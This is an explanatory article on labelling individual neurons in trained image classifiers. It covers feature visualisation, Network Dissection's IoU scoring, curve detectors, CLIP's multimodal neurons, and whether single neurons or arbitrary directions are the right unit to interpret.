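# Labelling neurons in trained image classifiers, and why the labels do not guarantee understanding

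## What it means to label a neuron after training

Neuron labelling is a method of studying trained neural networks. Researchers examine a network's internal components one at a time and give each a short description of the inputs that make it respond, such as "dog head", "lamp" or "curve". The method is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It developed around image classifiers, which take the pixels of a photograph and return a score for each category on a fixed list.

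Engineers choose an image classifier's architecture, a sequence of layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights), but they don't write the rules the network uses to classify images. A training procedure changes the weights little by little until the network's scores agree with the categories that people have assigned to a large set of photographs. In 2012 one of these networks, AlexNet, won the annual contest on ImageNet, a database of photographs sorted into categories. The right category was missing from AlexNet's five highest-scoring categories on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up (Chen, Covert and Lee, 2022, *Neuron interpretation*, University of Washington lecture).

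Training an image classifier rewards correct scores but doesn't require any part of the network to be readable, so researchers who want to know why a network works so well have to study it afterwards. This is called post-hoc inspection, and neuron labels are one of its products. A neuron label is a phrase that a person or program proposes after looking at a sample of what makes the neuron respond, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

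### What a neuron computes

In the simplest kind of network, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and the sum is 0.666. A final step replaces any negative sum with zero. Because the sum here is positive, the neuron outputs 0.666, which is called its activation for that input.

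Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same arithmetic to each small patch of the image. In an example from a lecture by Desai and Li (2025), the image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and a neuron's weights form a filter of 5 by 5 by 3 numbers. For each patch, the neuron multiplies the 75 weights by the corresponding values in the image, then adds the products and a constant to get a single number. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so sliding it over the whole image produces a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, called the neuron's activation map. High values mark the places where the patch matches the filter's pattern. Because the weights are the same everywhere, the neuron detects that pattern wherever it occurs.

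A layer has many such filters, often hundreds, and the next layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps they produce. A neuron several layers up can therefore respond to an arrangement of edges and textures that no single filter over raw pixels could match. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" only for a single position in it, but here "neuron" means the whole channel. To get one number per image, researchers usually take the map's maximum or average.

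### Two ways of looking

The older labelling method needs no special mathematics. A researcher runs a large collection of images (the probe set) through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, sorts the images by activation, and looks at the top of the list. If those images all contain lamps, "lamp" is the obvious label. Because the images are real photographs, they resemble the network's inputs in use. A careful researcher can also look further down the list, at images that activate the neuron only moderately.

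Chen and colleagues point out that if a neuron's top images all show baseballs, it is hard to tell whether the neuron responds to the shape, the colour or the stitching. In their own slides, the captions for patches that excite neurons in a late layer are tentative and read "Text? Dog torsos?" and "Spiky things? Faces or wheels?"

Feature visualisation tries to avoid this problem by making an image from scratch. A network's output changes smoothly enough with its input that a program can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or greener would raise a given neuron's activation. The program starts from random noise, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps for most of their pictures of neurons in GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier also known as InceptionV1.

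Done naively, this fails. The program finds an image full of fine, meaningless-looking patterns to which the neuron responds strongly and which no camera would produce. Researchers therefore add a second term to the quantity they maximise:

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x (for a convolutional neuron, summed over the map), R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some methods push the image toward looking natural in other ways, such as a hard constraint on the image or a blur after every step.

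R is difficult to choose because somebody has to decide what "natural" means. Penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels removes the noise, but Olah and colleagues observe that it also discourages genuine edges. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A stronger approach restricts the search to images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, from 2016, reports that images made this way "look almost real". However, a viewer can no longer easily tell which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which come from what the second network learned from photographs.

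So the picture depends partly on the penalty, which people designed. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new penalties because earlier pictures were less recognisable. The research group Explainable Intelligent Systems argues in an essay that researchers keep changes to the procedure that make the pictures more intelligible to them, so intelligible pictures are weak evidence that the network itself is intelligible. This seems right, but the pictures still have some value. The penalty is the same for every neuron, so if one neuron's picture shows fur and another's shows balls, the difference must come from the network.

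Using both methods on the same neuron helps. Olah and colleagues describe one whose synthesised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then asked the program for several images at once, with a bonus for making them differ, and some came out with no eyes at all. The better guess was fur texture. The real photographs broadly agreed, and among them was a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur. (Researchers have since made feature visualisation fail in more serious ways, which bear on what anyone can prove about a label.)

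### Digits, cats and lamps

The optimisation method goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a University of Montreal technical report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who called it activation maximisation. Instead of adding a penalty term, they held the overall size of the image vector fixed, ‖x‖ = ρ, and used gradient ascent to increase the neuron's activation. They applied the method to networks trained without category labels to model 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, not to classifiers.

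For each neuron (in their networks, a single number per image), Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. In the third layer, some of the patterns for digits looked like pseudo-digits, and in one of the networks trained on natural patches, some neurons detected corners. They also fed the pattern found for each neuron to the other neurons, and found that it mostly excited the neuron it was found for. They concluded that interpretation "is possible at the unit level", which they thought counter-intuitive. When they tried patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended at the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were so simple.

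The "cat neuron" came three years later, in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), presented at a conference in 2012. Le, Ranzato and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector for something like a face could arise without labels. They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, so this was again not a classifier. It was not convolutional either, since its weights differed from place to place in the image.

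After training, the team used labels to test the neurons. They showed the network images with and without faces, tried 20 thresholds on every neuron, and reported the best result. The best neuron for faces sorted 81.7% of the images correctly, and the best one for cat faces about 75%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 64.8% on either set. The neurons' scores are slightly inflated because the team used the same images to choose each neuron and to score it. The effect is small, since the best neuron for cats in an untrained copy of the network reached only 66.0%. Training had clearly made some neurons better at separating these images. When the team removed every frame in which a standard program detected a face from the training data, the best face neuron's score fell to 72.5%. The team described these neurons as detectors for faces, human bodies and cat faces, but "detector" overstates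 the cat neuron's accuracy, since it was wrong on about a quarter of the images.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studies a convolutional classifier with AlexNet's architecture, trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, bookstore or art gallery. The training data contained no object labels. The team first deleted regions from each photograph one by one, always choosing the region whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In 87% of bedroom photographs, the bed was among the last regions left.

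Researchers in one study collected the images that most strongly activated each neuron from a set of about 200,000. They found the region of each image that caused the response by covering small squares in turn and measuring how the activation changed. They showed crowd workers the top 60 images for a neuron, cropped to those regions. The workers described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme by type, from simple colours to whole scenes. The researchers also planted three images that clearly did not belong, to identify careless workers. A neuron's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%.

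Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues found 15 that responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The number of neurons per kind of object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it is (0.54). They claimed that object detectors emerge from learning to classify scenes, and they supported the workers' labels by comparing the regions that excited each neuron with hand-drawn outlines of objects in a separate database. They also reported that 115 of the 256 neurons did not detect objects, and they could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

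This result is the most convincing of the early ones, because the labels came from people with no stake in the answer and were then checked against outlined objects. But the precision figure describes only the 60 images, out of some 200,000, that activated each neuron most strongly.

### What "understanding" could mean

Suppose that a neuron carries the label "lamp" and that everyone who looks at its top images agrees. The label might then let a person predict whether the neuron's activation will be high on a new photograph. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) takes this as the goal for most labels in the literature. It treats a label as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so the label must also be right about images on which the activation is low. In the paper's example, a neuron for pets responds to images of two dogs and a cat,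 but not to images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who checks only the first three images will find that "animal" and "pet" both fit perfectly, and needs the other three to see that "animal" is wrong.

Current methods test this kind of prediction automatically. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) scores a label by generating images of what it describes, then measuring how strongly the neuron responds to them and how well its activation separates them from unrelated images. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels and refine them over several rounds, and an image generator to supply the test images. As the paper acknowledges, when a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the search may improve the score by following just one of them.

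Understanding a neuron could also mean knowing what happens when it is changed. The usual experiment is ablation, which switches the neuron off and measures how the network's output changes. In Feucht and Bau's example, removing a single neuron labelled "snow" from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, compare this inquiry to asking how the gears of a clock fit together. A label can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without predicting the effect of changing it, because later layers may ignore the neuron or other neurons may carry the same information. In a layer with six lamp neurons, removing one might change the output very little.

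At its most ambitious, labelling neurons means explaining the network's decisions, both why it called a particular photograph a bedroom and what it relies on in general. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled neurons to explain single predictions. Such an explanation requires that the labels are right, that the labelled neurons drive the decision, and that the neurons without a good label matter little. In the scene classifier of 2014, neurons without a good label would have made up a good part of the last convolutional layer. A wrong label can also do harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, apparently using a neuron for lung opacity. The neuron actually responds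 to markings particular to one hospital, so a clinician who trusted the label would trust the diagnosis in the mistaken belief that it was based on lung opacity.

The findings so far held for the images, neurons and networks that researchers examined. A guarantee is a stronger claim, which either holds for every input in a stated range or comes with a stated probability of being wrong. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee of the second kind. It applies to a fixed, finite list of candidate labels and to probe images drawn at random from some source. With a probability chosen in advance, all the measured matches between the neuron and the labels are within a calculable margin of the true matches over all images from that source. More probe images make the margin smaller.

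That guarantee covers only predictions of activations on images from the same source, so it doesn't extend to X-rays from a different hospital. Even a label that fits well doesn't guarantee how ablating the neuron will affect the network or how the network reaches its decisions. A guarantee about ablation would have to bound the change in the network's output across a stated range of images, and one about decisions would have to cover every route from pixels to score.

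People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what labels are worth. Some hold that labels are discoveries about how trained networks organise themselves. Cammarata restated this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that most neurons are readable with good enough tools. Others hold that the single neuron is the wrong thing to label, because networks spread what they represent over combinations of neurons, though Shone and Dunlap (2026) recently reopened that question for language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Still others hold that designers must build readability into a network from the start, because inspecting it afterwards cannot be relied on to make it readable.

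## The case that labelled neurons are real discoveries

*Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), gives the fullest statement of the view that neuron labels are discoveries. They compare their work with early microscopy. Robert Hooke only drew the cells he saw, but the cells were real, and biologists later built a science on them. Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839, and Olah and colleagues imitate him with three claims about neural networks. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand. The second is that the weights connecting features form circuits, small mechanisms that people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits arise in different networks trained on different tasks. They call these claims speculative and mention that Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong.

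They define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, though it is often a single neuron. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they came to believe that the typical one has an understandable meaning. A sceptic will reply that people are good at finding meaning in pictures. Supporters therefore need evidence that depends less on personal judgement: a way to score labels, detectors that also appear in other networks, and an account of how the weights produce them.

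### Scoring a label against outlined objects

Crowd workers named the neurons in the 2014 scene classifier. This is slow, and later networks have thousands of neurons in a single layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling in *Network Dissection* (2017).

The program needs images in which people have already marked where each thing is. Bau and colleagues made such a collection, called Broden, by merging five existing data sets. Its 1,197 concepts include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

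To label a neuron, the program runs every Broden image through the network and keeps the neuron's activation maps. It then finds the threshold T that only 0.5% of the values across all the maps exceed. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so a neuron with generally small activations has the same chance of a label as one with large activations.

An activation map is much coarser than the image (13 by 13 numbers in AlexNet's last convolutional layer). The program therefore enlarges the map to the size of the image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T make up the neuron's active area. The program then compares the active area with the outlines of every concept in turn, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together:

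IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the active area of neuron k on image x, L_c(x) is the set of pixels in x that carry concept c, and the bars denote the number of pixels. Both sums include only images with labels of the concept's type, so an image that nobody annotated for materials can't lower the IoU for "metal". The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and if that IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector for the concept.

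Suppose a neuron's active area totals 10,000 pixels, the concept covers 8,000, and they overlap on 1,500. Together they cover 10,000 + 8,000 − 1,500 = 16,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500 / 16,500, or about 0.09. That is more than twice the threshold, so the program accepts the label, even though 85% of the active area lies outside the concept and the neuron misses 81% of the concept's pixels.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is well above chance, even though it sounds very low. If a neuron's active pixels fell at random, they would cover about 0.5% of any concept, and the IoU would stay below roughly 0.005, although with 1,197 concepts to try, a rare one could score higher by luck. The 0.5% rule also limits how high a score can go. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels, a neuron whose active area lies entirely inside it scores only 0.1. An IoU just above 0.04 is therefore decent evidence that the neuron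 and the concept are related, but poor evidence that the label describes the neuron.

Scores vary a good deal. In networks trained on scenes, the best train detector in ResNet scored 0.293, while the best house detector in VGG scored 0.070. Both networks are standard image classifiers, deeper than AlexNet. Bau and colleagues point out that one GoogLeNet neuron among the dog detectors, with an IoU of 0.152, was also active on horses, and that one among the aeroplane detectors was active on white ellipsoids. They also report that using a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

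### How many neurons got labels, and where

Bau and colleagues compared the program's labels with people's descriptions of neurons in the AlexNet trained on scenes. They took the crowd workers' descriptions from the 2014 study and counted a neuron as interpretable if new raters confirmed its description. For those neurons, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase fitted most of them. The raters did not know whether the phrase came from a person or the program.

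| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Interpretable | Human phrases accepted | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 91% | 71% |

People could describe 882 of the 1,376 neurons, or 64%. The program's labels did worse than the human phrases in every layer, though they came closest in the last. This comparison leaves out the neurons that nobody could describe, such as 62 of the 256 in layer 5.

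In the longer journal version by Zhou and colleagues, 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons in the first layer responded to colours and 19 to textures. In the last layer, 114 of the 194 interpretable neurons responded to objects. One would expect this progression if each layer builds on the one before.

Some of the program's failures occur because it can only choose labels that Broden contains. A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly, however clear its behaviour is. Bau and colleagues found that Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of first-layer neurons well. In higher layers, people labelled one neuron "windows" and another "horizontal lines", while the program labelled them "chequered" and "crosswalk". It is hard to say which label was right for the first.

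Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting the distinct concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, it came second. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene requires recognising the objects in it. The order of architectures partly reflects the size of the layer, which has over 2,000 neurons in ResNet and 256 in AlexNet. VGG had the most concepts relative to its number of neurons.

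The training task also made a large difference. In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. A network might learn to restore the colours of a grey photograph or to put scrambled pieces of an image back in order. AlexNets trained this way had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The one that learned to add colour saw only colourless images and had almost no colour detectors. Some object and part detectors appeared in the network that learned to predict a video's sound from its frames, a task where recognising people and cars would help. A network that Zhou and colleagues trained to write captions had many object detectors.

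These differences between networks are good evidence for the discovery view. The same program labelled every network with the same vocabulary, so if the labels only reflected what Broden's makers had in mind, they should not follow the training task so closely. Bau and colleagues also found that random mixtures of a layer's neurons matched far fewer concepts than the individual neurons did.

Zhou and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on scenes, and 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. Of the 117 that changed, 47 kept a preference for similar shapes, 31 for similar textures and 18 for similar colours. Two dog neurons came to detect horses and cows, and a third switched from white dogs to waterfalls. That switch is less surprising if the neuron had always responded to something white and streaky, and was labelled "dog" only because ImageNet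 contains many dogs.

On their project page, Bau and colleagues call interpretable neurons "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque.

### A family of curve detectors

Network Dissection applies one shallow test to every neuron, whereas Olah and colleagues tested a handful of neurons in InceptionV1 in as many ways as they could think of. Their main example is a family of neurons in a fairly early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) devote all of *Curve Detectors* to ten of these neurons, a study they expected to take a week but that took months.

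Feature visualisation produced a curve for these neurons every time, even when the optimisation rewarded differences between the images. The photographs that activated the neurons most were more ambiguous. For neuron 379, many of them showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs might have labelled it "clock".

To see the neuron's full range of behaviour, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without knowing their activations, into four groups: curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. The images came in equal numbers from each band of activation, so most were not among those that activated the neuron most strongly. Almost all the images with high activations showed curves in the preferred orientation. Those with lower activations showed curves that were too flat, interrupted or slightly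 turned. The most negative values, measured before the network sets negative values to zero, came from curves facing away from the preferred orientation.

Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and its activations are usually weak. Many of these weak activations, however, came from images that Cammarata had not classified as curves. Weak activations may matter little to later layers, so the team weighted each image by how much it added to the neuron's average activation, and curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55%. The team attributes the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. For some of these images, they visualised which neurons in the previous layer had driven the activation, and found faint curves. Their explanation is plausible, but the team that proposed the label also judged the images that didn't seem to fit it.

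The team also tested the neuron with a program that draws arcs of any radius and orientation, a technique from neuroscience. A drawn arc contains no clock face, fur or wheel, so if the neuron responds, the curve must be the cause. Some simple arcs raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over ordinary images. Changing the colour and brightness made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at an angle had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded the corner. When the team rotated photographs that activated one neuron in the family, its activation fell and its neighbour's rose.

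The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve at this angle" therefore predicts the neuron's typical response, but it is a bad predictor for some drawn curves.

### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

All these tests look only at the number a neuron outputs for each image. Olah and colleagues also looked at the weights that produce that number. These weights begin to make sense once the neurons in the previous layer have labels.

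The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors. Each connects to a full curve detector of the same orientation through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that the large positive weights in this grid lie along an arc, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. Suppose each weight on the arc is 0.2 and the simpler detector outputs 1 at five positions. If all five lie on the arc, they add 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the sum. If they lie off it, they add zero or a slightly negative amount. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that line up into a longer one. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they lower the sum. In the next full detector in the family, which responds most strongly to a slightly different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is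 rotated to match.

The later layers also fit this account, since the neurons that take strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. But the account simplifies the network a little. The 5-by-5 grid comes from multiplying two successive steps of arithmetic together, which ignores a step between them that sets negative values to zero. Olah and colleagues also do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

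If this account of the weights is right, a person who knows it should be able to write a curve detector without training anything. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes doing this with a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from simple filters to curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then showed drawn curves to both the handwritten and the trained neurons. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations, although the handwritten neurons handled colour and texture less well.

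An account of a neuron's weights is much stronger evidence than a label taken from pictures. Neuron 379's top images fitted both "clock" and "curve", and they don't show how the neuron will respond to an image unlike any of them. The same weights apply to every image, so an account of them can be used to predict responses to images nobody has looked at. Unlike a caption, the account can also be tested by building a detector from it by hand, since a detector based on a wrong account would probably have responded to the wrong things. Penalty terms chosen to make generated pictures look natural also have no effect on the weights.

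Even so, the handwritten detector shows only that the mechanism is enough to produce this behaviour on drawn curves. The trained neurons may also do other things through the small weights that no one has explained. The reading of the weights depends on the labels of the earlier neurons, so any mistake in those labels would carry over into it.

Olah and colleagues traced how the higher layers of InceptionV1 recognise dog heads. For three layers, the network has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, with negative weights between them. It then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. In neurons that detect a head together with a neck, the weights favour a head only on the correct side of the neck. A network could have used a cruder detector, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah also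 reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a dispute over whether removing selective neurons matters more than removing others.

The best evidence that researchers don't just find what they look for, such as curves and dog heads, is a family of neurons that puzzled them at first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons in the early layers that respond where fine detail on one side of a patch meets smooth, blurry texture on the other. A sharp object in front of an out-of-focus background produces this pattern along its edge, so the neurons probably help the network find object boundaries. No one had thought to look for these neurons, but once Olah and colleagues had a description, they could test it with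 most of the methods they had used for curves.

### The same detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues hope for something like a periodic table of visual features, which would be of little general use if labelled neurons were accidents of one training run. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and a few such low-level features in networks trained on scenes. They call this evidence "anecdotal". Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from three random starts and got similar numbers of detectors each time, but this does not show that the detectors were the same.

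*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) presents a way to find matching neurons in different vision networks without labelling them. A generative network produces 1,600 images, which a set of other networks then process. The procedure compares the responses of each neuron in the generator with those of each neuron in another network, and keeps the pairs in which each neuron is among the other's five closest matches. If a generator neuron has such a partner in every other network, that neuron and all its partners are together called a Rosetta neuron. Several of these groups often respond to much the same thing, such as edges or faces, so the procedure clusters them.

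No person chooses what to look for in this procedure, so people's expectations have little influence on it. The matches also helped the generator recreate sketches and cartoons that someone supplied.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the matching to transformers, the architecture behind most current models. In vision, it pairs image-generating networks with networks trained to match images to text, at five sizes, up to about 4 billion weights per network. It shows the top-activating images for matched neurons at every size, so matched neurons are not limited to small convolutional networks.

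Still, two neurons can respond alike without detecting the same thing. Olah and colleagues note that a neuron for fur texture and a neuron for a dog's body would be highly correlated on ordinary photographs. To rule this out, they would want to find matching neurons across several layers of several networks and show that similar weights connect them. The claim that features recur across networks is therefore well supported for edges, curves and other early features, but less so for faces and objects.

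Curve detectors also appear in transformers, though not necessarily as single neurons. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, repeated the rotation test on a transformer image classifier and found curve detectors in its second layer, each tied to a particular angle and together covering all angles. These detectors were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts judged such features clearly more interpretable than single neurons in every layer.

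### Spider-Man in a photograph, a drawing and a word

A dog-head neuron might respond to a texture that dog heads share, but this kind of explanation is less plausible for the neurons in CLIP, a system OpenAI released in early 2021. CLIP learned from images on the internet paired with their captions. It has one network for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption produce similar outputs.

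*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neuron 244, in the next-to-last layer of a mid-sized version of CLIP's image network. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, to spiders, and to images of the word "spider". By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographed faces barely responds to drawn ones and does not respond to text. A red and blue costume and a printed word have no shape, colour or texture in common, so the connection between them has to be their meaning, or at least their association in captions.

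"Spider-Man" is a loose label, though, since the neuron also responds to ordinary spiders. Goh and colleagues think of neurons like this as closer to a topic than to a person or thing. Their Donald Trump neuron combines a person with a topic. They labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and found that more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower activations, it responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. He was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied.

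While labelling, the team noticed that four images connected with black or gay rights had strongly negative activations. Because four is very few, they collected 20 more from the internet without looking at the activations. The new images fell roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. This is stronger evidence than the small number of images suggests, because the team formed the hypothesis on one set of images and tested it on another.

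Labels also helped researchers predict mistakes. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Writing "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat made CLIP 95.5% confident that the picture showed an iPod. The neurons make these errors easier to understand, but one of CLIP's developers had already noticed that it was learning to read, and someone could have tried adding text to images without studying neurons.

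CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but the same OpenAI team could not find a San Francisco neuron or explain the ability by combining neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the network stores the information as a direction or in some more complicated form. Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own, and the network represents them with combinations of neurons.

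### How researchers chose the examples

*Curve Detectors* gives three reasons for choosing to study curve detectors: they are a modest step beyond edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts; curves are easy to draw; and the neurons lie only a few layers from the input. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* also gives ease of study as a reason for starting with the early layers. Two members of the CLIP team found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through top-activating images, and the team picked the other neurons it displayed by hand.

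One well-tested example is enough to answer someone who doubts that meaningful neurons exist beyond the first layer, so it is fine to choose an easy case. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are such an example. But easy cases can't be used to estimate how common meaningful neurons are, and the same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The available counts of interpretable neurons use different standards. The 64% for AlexNet is the share of neurons for which crowd workers agreed on a phrase describing the top images. For CLIP, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and themselves judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% seemed to respond to several unrelated things, each of which made sense, and 6% made no sense to them. For InceptionV1, Olah estimated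 in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He wrote in the same slides that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

Neurons in InceptionV1's late layers were the hardest to interpret, and almost none in the last layer were easy. Cammarata has since retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. By Cammarata's count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If these results hold up, much of what looked like a limit of neuron labels was a fault in one old architecture.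 But "easily interpretable" is a much weaker standard than the one the curve detectors met, and nobody has rewritten the last layer by hand.

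## The case that single neurons are the wrong thing to label

The work on curve detectors tested neurons against people's expectations, but did not compare them with other ways of reading the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had made that comparison years earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and found that arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons.

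A layer with 256 neurons turns each image into 256 numbers, one per neuron, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. Sorting images by one neuron's activation sorts them along one axis, but they can be sorted just as easily along any other direction. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, and v is a list of weights, one per neuron, then the image's position along direction v is the weighted sum v · φ(x). Szegedy and colleagues picked the weights at random and looked at the images with the highest sums, both in networks for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. They judged by eye that these images had as much in common as the top images for a single neuron, and concluded that "there is no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations".

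This would make a neuron's label, such as "lamp", depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A surveyor who turns the map grid by 30 degrees records different coordinates for a town, although the town hasn't moved. Similarly, a rotation matrix Q turns a layer's activations φ(x) into r = Qφ(x), and the next layer can undo the rotation by multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ. The classifier's outputs would stay the same, but the layer would have 256 new axes and, if Szegedy and colleagues are right, 256 new and equally good labels.

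This evidence is limited because it depends on people judging a few top images by eye. A trained network tends to give similar images similar activations, so the images farthest along almost any direction in activation space will probably resemble each other in some way.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison using their IoU scores instead of a viewer's impression. Rotating the axes should change which concepts get a detector but not how many if concepts lie along most directions, whereas it should destroy most of the matches if training lines concepts up with individual neurons. They applied a random rotation to the axes of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, then ran Network Dissection on the rotated axes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when they rotated the axes only part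 of the way.

Classification accuracy can't change in this test as long as the next layer rotates the activations back. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from rotated activations that aren't rotated back. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

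In these networks, then, neurons are not arbitrary directions. The test also suggests that Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference because they judged by top images. Zhou and colleagues show a random combination of neurons that seems to detect heads. Its top images look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection is lower than that of the best single neuron for heads.

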